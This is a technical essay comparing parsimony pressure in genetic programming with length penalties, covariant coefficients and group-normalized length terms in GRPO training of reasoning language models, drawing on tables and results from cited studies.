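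Average results can misrepresent the effect of a coefficient. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) investigated why parsimony pressure often lowers average performance. They found that "failed" populations pulled down the average and obscured the results of populations in which the penalty had worked. A drop in mean fitness could therefore describe very few of the actual runs. They also found that the relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicates whether it is succeeding or failing, so a researcher can check for failure during a run.

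### Luke and Panait's comparison

The broadest test of the linear penalty against its rivals is the one that Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, carried out. They used populations of 1,000 programs on four standard problems:

- artificial ant, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food
- the 11-bit multiplexer, in which three address bits select which of eight data bits to output
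- 5-bit parity, in which a program reports whether the number of ones in its input is even or odd
- symbolic regression, in which a program reproduces a curve from sample points.

Limiting tree depth was the most common control at the time, so Luke and Panait kept a depth limit of 17 and combined each of nine other methods with it. Besides the linear penalty, the nine included a multi-objective method, which treats fitness and size as separate goals, and double tournament, in which the winners of several tournaments on one criterion compete in a final tournament on the other. The comparison also included the Tarpeian method and methods that use size mainly to break ties.

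A comparison like this needs a rule for weighing size against fitness, because almost any method can produce small trees if fitness doesn't matter. One method dominates another if it does better on one measure and no worse on the other. Luke and Panait applied two thresholds of statistical significance to the differences. A stricter threshold makes it harder to show that a method shrinks trees, but it also makes a real loss of fitness more likely to go undetected.

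Some methods did well on one problem and poorly on another. Surprisingly, with fitness weighted at 32, no other method dominated the linear penalty on any of the four problems. The linear penalty was the oldest and simplest of the nine methods and had the worst reputation for needing adjustment. The documentation of ECJ, a software library that includes several of the methods, says the linear penalty performed best in the tests, closely followed by one of the tie-breaking methods. It recommends trying the linear penalty before anything more exotic, but warns that the weight may need careful tuning.

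ECJ's documentation gives the formula as $F = A R + S$, where $R$ is the fitness, $S$ is the size and $A$ is the weight. Size counts against a program, so lower values of $F$ are better and $R$ must be an error. When $A = 32$, dividing by 32 gives the earlier form with $c = 1/32$, so one unit of error counts as much as 32 nodes.

A single weight suited all four problems, which is odd because a unit of error means something different in each. Five-bit parity has 32 possible inputs and the 11-bit multiplexer has 2,048. If the error is the number of inputs that a program gets wrong, then going from all wrong to all right offsets the penalty for 1,024 nodes on parity and 65,536 on the multiplexer. Relative to the whole range of scores, the penalty was therefore 64 times heavier on parity. Perhaps the same weight suited both problems because getting one more input right offsets the penalty for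 32 nodes on each. That explanation doesn't extend to symbolic regression, where errors can be fractions.

Luke and Panait warned that the result might be due to a lucky choice of problems. The depth limit was also in force throughout, and would have contained the growth wherever the penalty was too weak. The comparison therefore supports a moderate linear penalty combined with a depth limit. It doesn't establish that the penalty would do as well alone, or that 32 is a good weight for problems other than the four tested.

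### Why the coefficient cancels under group normalization

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and this changes what a fixed coefficient means. Suppose that every response to a prompt has the same task reward, because all are right or all are wrong. The only differences in the penalized rewards then come from length. Subtracting the mean leaves $-\lambda(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_\ell$, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is

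$$\hat A_i = \frac{-\lambda(\ell_i - \bar\ell)}{\lambda\,\sigma_\ell} = -\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. If all four responses in the example were wrong, their advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 from shortest to longest, for a coefficient of 0.2 or of 0.000002. Average length would initially fall by 224 tokens per unit of $\eta$, more than twice the rate at which it grew in the original group without a penalty.

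Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct. They include the small constant that training code adds to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The coefficient remains only when $\lambda\sigma_\ell$ is small enough that this constant is not negligible by comparison.

Genetic programming has the same effect only under some selection methods. If all four candidates are right and $c$ is 0.001 per hundred tokens, selection in proportion to fitness lowers the average length by about half a token. A tournament of two lowers it by 125 tokens, because it compares only ranks, and any penalty ranks equally correct candidates by size. GRPO is therefore most like genetic programming with tournament selection, which most runs use.

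Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, analyse groups in which every answer is wrong. They argue that as the lengths in such a group converge, the advantages grow without limit and produce explosive updates. But under their own formula, the advantages are bounded for any given group size. Two responses of different lengths receive advantages of exactly +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The sensitivity to length does grow without limit. Two wrong answers of 500 and 501 tokens receive the same advantages as two of 500 and 5,000, so the pressure to shorten doesn't ease as the differences become trivial.

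Li and colleagues give the general formula, for groups in which rewards may differ. Let $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ be the group averages of the task reward and the length score. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the advantage under additive shaping is

$$\hat A = \frac{R-\bar R+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)}{\operatorname{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

The length term in the numerator has a fixed weight $\lambda$, regardless of the response's task reward. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can therefore raise its total reward by writing less even when $R$ provides no learning signal. They call this a compensatory effect and propose multiplying the reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term.

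Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes the effective weight of the size penalty vary from group to group, even though $\lambda$ is fixed. The square of this denominator is the variance of $R$, plus $\lambda^2$ times the variance of $S$, plus $2\lambda$ times their covariance. For example, a penalty of 0.3 spread over 8,192 tokens might be applied to a group of 16 responses whose lengths have a standard deviation of 550 tokens. If 15 answers are right, one is wrong and correctness is unrelated to length, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.08 of advantage. If all 16 answers are right, the same response loses 1.0, about twelve times as much.

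A genetic programmer can look for a coefficient that suits one problem, but language-model training applies a single $\lambda$ to thousands of prompts. On prompts that the model always or never solves, $\lambda$ doesn't affect the strength of the pressure toward shorter answers. On the rest, its effect depends on how evenly the answers divide between right and wrong.

How often groups tie depends on the mix of problems. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, all 16 responses will be wrong in 2.8 percent of groups. Ties among correct answers are probably far more common in a capable model. If it solves a problem 98 percent of the time, all 16 responses will be right in about 72 percent of groups.

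Even without a tie, a penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025), which proposes a different way to combine the two rewards, illustrates this with a group of six responses, three of them correct. A length penalty on the correct ones changes the rewards from 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0. The third response still scores higher than every wrong answer and would win a tournament against any of them, but it is now below the group mean. Its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so GRPO makes it less probable.

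### Results from training runs

Li and colleagues trained models with several values of $\lambda$ and compared them with their multiplicative method. At every value, responses quickly got shorter and the task reward fell. They conclude that additive shaping fails for any choice of $\lambda$. This is plausible for right-or-wrong rewards, even with very small coefficients, because the length pressure applies at full strength for any $\lambda$ above zero in groups where every response earns the same task reward. It can't hold in general for rewards from a reward model, because those scores hardly ever tie exactly, so training must approach ordinary GRPO as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

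Lee and colleagues tested an exact counterpart of linear parsimony pressure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for up to 1,200 steps, with groups of 16. In one configuration, the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus $0.3\,\ell/L$, plus a fixed bonus for correct formatting, where $\ell$ was the response length and $L$ was the limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by mean tokens.

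| Model | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 / 5,553 | 76.4 / 7,958 | 30.0 / 13,298 |
| No length penalty, step 1,000 | 88.8 / 4,091 | 77.6 / 6,277 | 33.3 / 11,836 |
| Length penalty, step 400 | 86.8 / 3,279 | 77.8 / 5,186 | 30.0 / 11,643 |
| Length penalty, step 1,200 | 68.0 / 561 | 40.2 / 965 | 0.0 / 1,810 |

By step 400 of training with the penalty, responses on MATH-500 were 41 percent shorter and accuracy had fallen by two points. Some of the shortening may not be due to the penalty, since training without one also shortened responses. By step 1,200, responses were a tenth of their original length, and accuracy had fallen by 21 points on MATH-500 and by half on MATH-Hard. The model solved none of the 30 AIME problems at that step.

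Genetic programmers associate this outcome with too large a coefficient, yet the coefficient was small by the standards of the four-response example. Between two properly formatted responses, a wrong answer would have to be about 27,000 tokens shorter than a right one to outscore it, which the 8,192-token limit made impossible. The collapse must therefore have had another cause. The two candidates are tied groups and the steady preference for shorter responses among the wrong answers in mixed groups, and Lee and colleagues blame both. Ties among correct answers are unlikely to be enough on their own, because in one of two runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the model kept 84.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500.

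Lee and colleagues report the uniform penalty from a single run, which can't show whether this coefficient always destroys accuracy by step 1,200 or only sometimes. Soule and Foster's failed populations are a reason to be careful with that figure.

Despite the cancellation, the coefficient still matters over a whole run, since mixed groups respond to it. Chang and colleagues compared penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token in 250 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They penalized only correct answers, and within those only the text after the final answer first appeared. The smaller penalty gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy but a 4.4 percent smaller reduction in length.

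To restore control over the coefficient, Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out tied groups, those in which the answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO shortened responses as much in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600. But DAPO also penalizes responses that approach the maximum length, and Chang and colleagues credit this penalty for the speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out tied groups. Leaving them out removes the groups in which every answer is wrong, where rewarding brevity does the most harm, but it also removes those in which every answer is right, where shorter responses are presumably safest.

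## Covariant parsimony pressure and group-normalized length terms

A fixed coefficient stays the same while the relation between length and score changes from one generation or prompt to the next. Researchers in both fields have therefore designed penalties that depend on the current candidates. In genetic programming, *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) derives a coefficient that keeps average program size under control from one generation to the next. In language-model training, several length terms compare each response with the others in its group. The two approaches look like the same method because both use statistics of the current candidates.

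### A coefficient that cancels growth

With proportional selection and symmetric crossover, average size changes by the covariance of fitness and size, divided by average fitness. To keep the average constant, the adjusted fitness must have zero covariance with size. Setting the penalized covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell) - c\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$, to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}$$

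The program recalculates $c$ in every generation because the covariance and the variance both change. The coefficient $c$ is also the slope of the least-squares line that predicts fitness from size, so the adjusted fitness is, up to a constant, the part of fitness that this line doesn't predict.

For the group of four responses, the formula gives 0.1 per hundred tokens, the value that brought the covariance to zero in the previous section. The adjusted rewards, from shortest to longest, are −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2. Proportional selection can't use negative scores, but adding 0.6 to each reward removes them and leaves the covariance at zero. The selection probabilities are then 1/6, 1/2, 0 and 1/3, and the expected length of a selected response is still 500 tokens. GRPO doesn't need the added constant because its advantages can be negative.

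The correction weakens the reward signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, it shrinks the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong responses by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.2, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.8. Since $\rho^2$ can't exceed 1, correct responses never score lower on average than wrong ones, which a fixed coefficient doesn't guarantee. A single correct response can still score lower than a wrong one if it is more than $1/c$ tokens longer, which is 1,000 tokens in this group.

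The penalty doesn't have to be linear. The source file HeuristicLab's *CovariantParsimonyPressure.cs*, from a software package for heuristic search, subtracts $c\,\ell^k$ and computes

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,\ell^k)}$$

which is the same coefficient as before when $k = 1$. The argument works for any length term that covaries with length, so it can also give the weight at which a language-model penalty would stop growth.

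### Following a chosen size

The same algebra can make average size follow a schedule. Let $\Delta$ be the target for the next generation minus the current average $\mu$. Setting the expected change equal to $\Delta$ gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell) - c\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f - c\,\mu} = \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell) - \Delta\bar f}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell) - \Delta\mu}$$

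Suppose a population has an average fitness of 40, an average size of 150 nodes, a size variance of 900 and a covariance between size and fitness of 120. Without control, the average size would grow by three nodes in the next generation. A parsimony coefficient of 0.133 holds it at 150, and 0.107 lets it grow by one node.

Poli and colleagues show runs of 500 generations on the 6-bit multiplexer, which has two address bits and four data bits. They compared five versions of the control:

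- a constant target of 150 nodes
- a sinusoidal target, $150 + 50\sin((t+1)/50)$ in generation $t$, which moves between 100 and 200 nodes and repeats about every 314 generations
- a linear target of $150 + t$ nodes
- a capped version, with no control until the average reached 250 nodes and a target of 250 from then on
- the basic coefficient $\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell)/\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$, with no explicit target.

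The versions with a target gave what the paper calls complete control over average size. The basic coefficient kept the average near its initial value but let it drift a little, because it sets only the expected change to zero. A chance increase therefore becomes the starting point for the next generation. With an explicit target, the next coefficient corrects the error.

### The cost in fitness

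Controlling program size is of little use if the programs stop improving. According to Kronberger (2010), in *Symbolic Regression for Knowledge Discovery*, Poli and McPhee found no loss of solution quality on simple regression problems whose targets were single-variable polynomials of degree six or nine. Kronberger tried the method on harder data from two artificial benchmarks, Breiman-I and Friedman-I, and on measurements from an industrial chemical process. Each population had 2,000 programs and evolved for 50 generations.

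The table gives average program size in nodes at the end of the run, followed by the best program's fit to the training data. The fit is the squared correlation between the program's output and the target, averaged over 30 runs. The static limits were 250 nodes and 17 levels. The dynamic limit starts low and rises only when a deeper tree is the best found so far.

| Data | Static limits | Dynamic depth limit | Covariant parsimony pressure |
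|---|---|---|---|
| Breiman-I | 197 / 0.79 | 96 / 0.78 | 33 / 0.59 |
| Friedman-I | 193 / 0.80 | 61 / 0.79 | 70 / 0.76 |
| Chemical process | 166 / 0.85 | 54 / 0.84 | 92 / 0.74 |

Covariant parsimony pressure prevented bloat but gave the worst fit on all three data sets. On two of them, the dynamic limit produced smaller programs that fitted better, so small size doesn't explain the poor fit. Covariant parsimony pressure is also meant to keep average program size constant, but on the two artificial benchmarks the average fell.

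Kronberger suspects that tournament selection caused the poor fit. The derivation assumes that a program's chance of selection is proportional to its adjusted fitness, while a tournament uses only ranks. Poli and McPhee had success with tournaments of two, and in the group of four, a tournament of two keeps the average at 500 tokens. But a tournament of six, the size listed in Kronberger's settings, picks the 400-token response 82 percent of the time and lowers the average to 462. In extreme cases, Kronberger saw tournament selection shrink a whole population to the minimum size within a few generations. However, his description is inconsistent, since he elsewhere gives proportional selection as the method for these experiments. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the poor fit came from the coefficient itself or from using it with a selection method it wasn't designed for.

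GRPO would suit the coefficient better than a large tournament does, because advantages depend on the sizes of the reward differences. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the covariance, but a covariance of zero remains zero. With the adjusted rewards above, average length initially doesn't change, and even a large step of $\eta = 1$ lowers it by only 13 tokens.

### Length terms normalized within a group

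Language-model researchers use group statistics for a different purpose, to avoid penalizing hard problems more than easy ones. A per-token penalty is larger for a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens than for an easy one that needs 500. A group-normalized length term instead compares each response's length with the lengths of the other responses to the same prompt.

One example comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. As Li and colleagues give it, the term added to the reward depends on where a response lies between the shortest and longest in its group:

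$$S_i = \frac12 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives $S_i$, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $\min(0, S_i)$, so it never gets a bonus for being short.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{\ell_i - m}{s}\right) & \text{if correct} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

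where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so even a very long correct response scores higher than a wrong one.

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to the prompt. Li and colleagues' summary of the method calculates them over the whole group, which makes little difference in the group of four but can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose the correct responses have 400 and 800 tokens, and the wrong ones have 200 and 8,000. The sigmoid values of the two correct responses differ by 0.46 when normalized over the correct responses alone, but by only 0.03 when normalized over the whole group, because both are short compared with 8,000 tokens. A single very long wrong response would almost remove the incentive to prefer the shorter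 correct one.

### Whether the methods correspond

The table below compares the methods on the same four lengths, varying which answers are correct. Each entry is the covariance between the final reward and length in hundreds of tokens, before any division by the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive value means average length initially grows. The Kimi term and Arora and Zanette's penalty both have a weight of 0.2.

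| Correct responses | No control | Covariant coefficient | Kimi k1.5 term | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 800 tokens | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 200 and 600 tokens | −0.50 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.50 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |

In the original group (first row), both group-normalized terms leave about four fifths of the covariance, so length still grows. The Kimi term would need a weight of about 1.09 to stop this growth. Arora and Zanette's penalty would need an $\alpha$ of about 1.04, which is outside its permitted range, so no setting of their method can keep average length from rising in a group like this one.

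When correct answers tend to be shorter, as in the second row, length would fall even without any control. The Kimi term speeds up the fall, and Arora and Zanette's penalty hardly affects it. The covariant coefficient becomes −0.1, which rewards length and cancels the fall. Anyone who wants shorter responses would have to replace negative coefficients with zero.

In the tied groups in the last two rows, the covariant coefficient is zero because rewards that don't vary can't covary with length. A covariant penalty therefore avoids the full-strength pressure that a fixed penalty exerts on tied groups under GRPO, but it also can't shorten the answers to a problem that the model always solves.

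The methods don't correspond, then, but there is an exact relation between covariant pressure and the simplest kind of normalized penalty. If $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the standard deviations of reward and length, the covariant penalty is

$$c\,\ell = \rho\,\sigma_r\,\frac{\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

This is a penalty on length in units of the group's standard deviation, with a weight of $\rho\,\sigma_r$. A group-normalized term has a similar scale but a constant weight. Normalization treats 400 and 800 tokens the same as 4,000 and 8,000. The correlation $\rho$ determines how much penalty is needed to cancel growth. In the group of four, $\rho\,\sigma_r$ is about 0.22, so a plain standardized penalty with a weight of 0.2 would happen to come close. In the second row, the same weight would add to the shortening.

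### Results with group-normalized terms

Arora and Zanette's method shortened responses in practice. They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. For the larger model, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 cut the average response on MATH500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1 percent. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 cut the average on AIME 2024 from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

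Some of that shortening would have happened without the penalty, since training with $\alpha = 0$ also reduced length on both benchmarks. Compared with that run, training with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 22 percent fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 77 percent fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With $\alpha = 0.4$, responses shrank quickly and accuracy fell more, probably because the model couldn't adapt in time.

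The larger saving on easy problems is consistent with the table, because easy problems produce many groups in which every answer is correct. With the table's values, about four such groups would offset the growth from one group like the original.

Arora and Zanette left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards because it can cancel $\alpha$ when every response is correct. When they restored the division as a test, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

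Li and colleagues later tested the penalty for 800 steps and reported much worse results. Standard GRPO scored 87.2 on MATH500 at 5,788 tokens. With the penalty, the score fell to 76.0 at 1,349 tokens for a weight of 0.01, and to 60.5 at 1,265 tokens for a weight of 0.2. The penalty did not lower the score on the harder AIME 2024, where the penalized runs scored 41.4 and 41.3 and standard GRPO scored 41.0.

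They blame the division by the standard deviation of length. On easy prompts the responses become similar in length, so a difference of a few tokens counts as a large deviation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the sigmoid limits the penalty to $\alpha$, and a difference of at most 0.01 in reward should have little effect on its own. Li and colleagues say all their experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette had removed. That division would explain why a twentyfold change in the weight altered response length on MATH500 by only 6 percent. The result is probably evidence against combining this penalty with GRPO's normalization, and weaker evidence about the penalty as Arora and Zanette used it.

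Li and colleagues also tried the Kimi term, but training collapsed and they omitted the scores. They attribute the collapse to the length term still acting on wrong answers. Under GRPO this effect would be severe. If all four responses in the example are wrong, average length initially falls by 204 tokens per unit of $\eta$ whatever the term's weight, almost as fast as under a plain linear penalty. Withholding the bonus for short wrong answers does little to prevent this, because the longer ones still lose reward.

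### Regression of scores on length

Because the covariant coefficient is a regression slope, it more closely resembles methods that use regression to remove the effect of length from a score. Huang and colleagues' post-hoc reward calibration (2024) estimates the part of a reward model's score that depends on length and subtracts it. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled version of the chat benchmark AlpacaEval (2024) fits a model of a judge's preferences that includes the difference in length between two responses, then estimates the win rate as if that difference were zero.

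A training run can look better or worse depending on the score used. Li and colleagues used the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval and an uncontrolled score for Arena-Hard-Auto. GRPO training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval but raised it from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while responses more than doubled in length on both. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the length control may explain only part of the contrast. Still, because the AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length, its fall is weaker evidence of worse responses than a fall in an uncontrolled score would be.

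These corrections treat a score's dependence on length as a bias in the judge or reward model, whereas covariant pressure acts on any relation between score and length, including one that arises because longer reasoning is more often right.

A training version of covariant pressure should subtract each group's mean reward and mean length before computing the regression slope. A slope fitted across many prompts also reflects differences between prompts, which don't affect length under a group-relative method. If hard prompts get long responses and low scores, the pooled slope can be negative even when the slope within every group is positive. Subtracting the pooled slope would then increase the pressure toward longer responses.

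### Estimating a covariance from eight responses

Covariance estimates are much less precise with a group of 8 or 16 responses than with a population of 2,000 programs. Even if reward and length are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of $n$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. When half the responses are correct, $\sigma_r$ is 0.5, so the weight $\rho\,\sigma_r$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.19 in a group of 8 and 0.13 in a group of 16.

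| Sample size | Typical chance correlation | Typical chance weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In a group of eight, chance alone produces weights about as large as the one that cancelled real growth in the example. About half of these weights would be negative, so they would reward length.

This noise doesn't necessarily make response length unstable. If the coefficient is computed from the same responses that the update uses, the adjusted rewards have exactly zero covariance with length in that sample, even if the coefficient is a poor estimate for the model as a whole. The noise does harm the reward, because the correction removes on average a fraction $1/(n-1)$ of its variance by chance, which is a seventh for groups of eight and a fifteenth for groups of 16. Some correct answers lose credit only because they happened to be long in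 a group where the other long answers were also correct.

Estimating a single pooled coefficient from the whole batch reduces the noise. Arora and Zanette sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. With batches of that size, the chance correlation after subtracting the group means would be about 0.07, if the groups have similar spreads. The pooled coefficient would cancel the total covariance, although individual groups could still push length up or down. But it is generally not zero in tied groups, so dividing by the standard deviation would again magnify the length term to full strength there. To avoid this, a trainer would have to drop either the division or the tied groups.

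### Allowing useful growth

The more serious objection to covariant pressure is that it treats useful growth the same as filler, in both programs and reasoning. Both come with a positive covariance between length and score, which the coefficient cancels. The more closely success depends on length, the closer $\rho^2$ is to 1 and the more of the reward signal disappears. If length alone determines the reward, every candidate gets the same adjusted score, leaving no signal for learning.

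A schedule resolves the objection only if the user knows roughly how much growth the problem needs. The capped multiplexer runs, for example, allowed free growth up to 250 nodes, but someone had to choose that limit. Poli and McPhee also suggested switching the pressure on and off during a run, but then the user has to decide when to switch.

In *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression*, Kronberger, Kommenda and Affenzeller (2011) score every program on both the training data and a separate validation set, then compute the correlation between the two scores across the population. They allow average program size to increase while the correlation is high, but treat a low correlation as a sign of overfitting and use covariant parsimony pressure to reduce average size. On two real-world data sets, the correlation was a usable indicator and the method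 reduced overfitting.

Kronberger's thesis uses a rank correlation with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, which detects overfitting earlier than waiting for average validation fitness to fall. It can give false alarms, because the correlation is also low when programs haven't yet learned much or when the population has converged on similar fitness values. The reduction in average size must also be gradual. If the target is far below the current average, the adjusted fitness depends mostly on size and little on how well programs fit the data.

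The second score is hard to find for language models. A program evolved for regression can run on new data points, but a response to a mathematics problem answers only that problem. Programming tasks are the closest to regression, since a trainer could score each response on two separate sets of tests and compare the results within a group. In conversation, a second reward model could provide the other score, and a low correlation between the two scores might indicate that the language model was exploiting the first reward model.

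Even with a good second score, the trigger would respond to overfitting, not to length inflation itself. Kronberger treats bloat and overfitting as separate problems that need separate controls, because either can occur without the other. Adding filler that leaves the answer unchanged would not change the scores on either set of tests, so the correlation would stay high and the responses could keep growing.

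## Adaptive coefficients and budget-conditioned rewards

Covariant pressure does not account for how well a run is going. If size and fitness covary to the same degree, it treats a population that has barely begun to fit the data like one that has finished. Other controls make the weight on size depend on success, so programs can grow while they improve and face more pressure afterwards. Some methods in language-model training resemble these controls more closely than length budgets do, although budgets are the more obvious comparison because they also vary from case to case.

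### A coefficient that follows the error

Zhang and Mühlenbein presented an adaptive coefficient in *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming* (1995). They treated genetic programming as statistical inference, in which the goal is to find the most probable program given the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program $A$ given data $D$ is proportional to $P(D\mid A)\,P(A)$. Negative logarithms turn the product into a sum:

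$$-\log P(A\mid D) = -\log P(D\mid A) - \log P(A) + \text{constant}$$

In information theory, the negative logarithm of an event's probability is the length of an ideal code for that event. The first term on the right is therefore the amount of information needed to correct the program's errors, and the second is the amount needed to write down the program. The most probable program has the shortest total description.

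A simple case shows how this puts a price on size. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that each node adds a fixed amount $b$ to the description. Multiplying the total by $2\sigma^2$ and dropping the constants gives

$$E + 2\sigma^2 b\,C$$

where $E$ is the sum of squared errors and $C$ is the program's size. A node costs more when the data are noisy, because a small improvement in fit is then more likely to come from fitting the noise. If the best program's error serves as the estimate of the noise, the price of a node falls as the best program improves.

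Bleuler, Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *Reducing Bloat in GP with Multiple Objectives*, give the adjusted error of program $i$ in generation $g$ as $F_i(g) = E_i(g) + \alpha(g)\,C_i(g)$. Selection favours low values, and the coefficient is

$$\alpha(g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T^2}\cdot\dfrac{E_{\text{best}}(g-1)}{\hat C_{\text{best}}(g)} & \text{if } E_{\text{best}}(g-1) > \varepsilon \\[3mm] \dfrac{1}{T^2}\cdot\dfrac{1}{E_{\text{best}}(g-1)\,\hat C_{\text{best}}(g)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

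Here $T$ is the number of training examples, $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of the best program, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the user will accept. The forecast of the best program's size, $\hat C_{\text{best}}$, is the latest size plus half of the latest change, a quarter of the change before that, and so on. If the best program stayed at 40 nodes and then grew to 50, the forecast is 55.

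The table gives the coefficient for ten training examples, a forecast of 50 nodes and an acceptable error of 0.1, with error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Error of the best program | Coefficient | Cost of 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 0.11 | 0.000022 | 0.00055 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The coefficient falls with the error until the error reaches 0.1, as expected from the description-length argument. It then jumps by a factor of about ninety and rises as the error keeps falling. The jump and the rise reflect a change of priority, since the search should concentrate on making programs smaller once the best program is good enough. Neither follows from the argument about noise.

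The formula depends on how one measures error. At the threshold, the coefficient changes by a factor of $1/E_{\text{best}}^2$, which is an increase only if the error is below 1. An exact solution has zero error, which makes the formula divide by zero, so the denominator needs a small floor.

Zhang and Mühlenbein tested the method by evolving neural networks for a medical diagnosis problem and several benchmarks. They reported that it produced small programs without losing the diversity needed to evolve accurate ones. Bleuler and colleagues also cite a comparison by Blickle in which the adaptive coefficient beat a constant one on a continuous regression problem but only matched it on a discrete problem.

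### Staged penalties and dynamic limits

A staged penalty ignores size until a program is good enough. In the version that Bleuler and colleagues call Two Stage, a program with error $E_i$ and $N_i$ edges (connections between nodes) has the adjusted error

$$F_i = \begin{cases} E_i + 1 & \text{if } E_i > \varepsilon \\ 1 - 1/N_i & \text{if } E_i \le \varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Every acceptable program scores below 1 and every other program scores above 1, so brevity cannot make up for an unacceptable error. Zhang and Mühlenbein's coefficient does not guarantee this. When one program reaches the acceptable error, the coefficient rises for the whole population, including programs still far from a solution.

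The staged penalty does nothing in a run that never finds an acceptable program, so bloat continues. Bleuler and colleagues therefore recommend adding an upper limit on size. They compared four conventional strategies with a multi-objective method, which keeps small programs that perform poorly in the population alongside large ones that perform well. On an even-parity problem, the multi-objective method found solutions faster and produced smaller programs than any of the four.

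Dynamic limits use success in the opposite way, to let programs grow. In Silva's dissertation, *Controlling Bloat* (2008), the limit starts at the size or depth of the largest initial program. A copy of a parent normally replaces a child that exceeds the limit. But if the child is better than every program found so far, it enters the population and raises the limit. Some versions can also lower the limit.

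Replacing oversized children with copies of their parents favors large parents, because they produce most of the oversized children. Under a high fixed limit, the population soon fills up with programs of nearly the maximum size. Silva argues that this bias toward large parents may help when the limit is low and rises slowly. A new best program above the old limit suggests that other good programs exist at the newly permitted sizes, and copying large parents quickly moves the population toward those sizes.

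Silva also tried a limit that rose or fell with average fitness on the total number of nodes in the population. When nodes ran short, the search discarded some programs. Across four standard problems, limits on individual programs controlled bloat more efficiently, although the shared limit did exceptionally well on symbolic regression. The shared limit may encourage bloat because the last nodes can only go to very small programs, and in the crossover bias theory, an abundance of small, unfit programs drives growth.

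Silva's experiments and Kronberger's results for a dynamic depth limit make a good case for this kind of control. It matched some of the best existing methods without adding a parameter for the user to set.

### Budgets written in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a language model to follow a length that the user requests. They added an instruction to each problem to think for a certain number of tokens, $B$, and used the reward

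$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|\ell - B|$$

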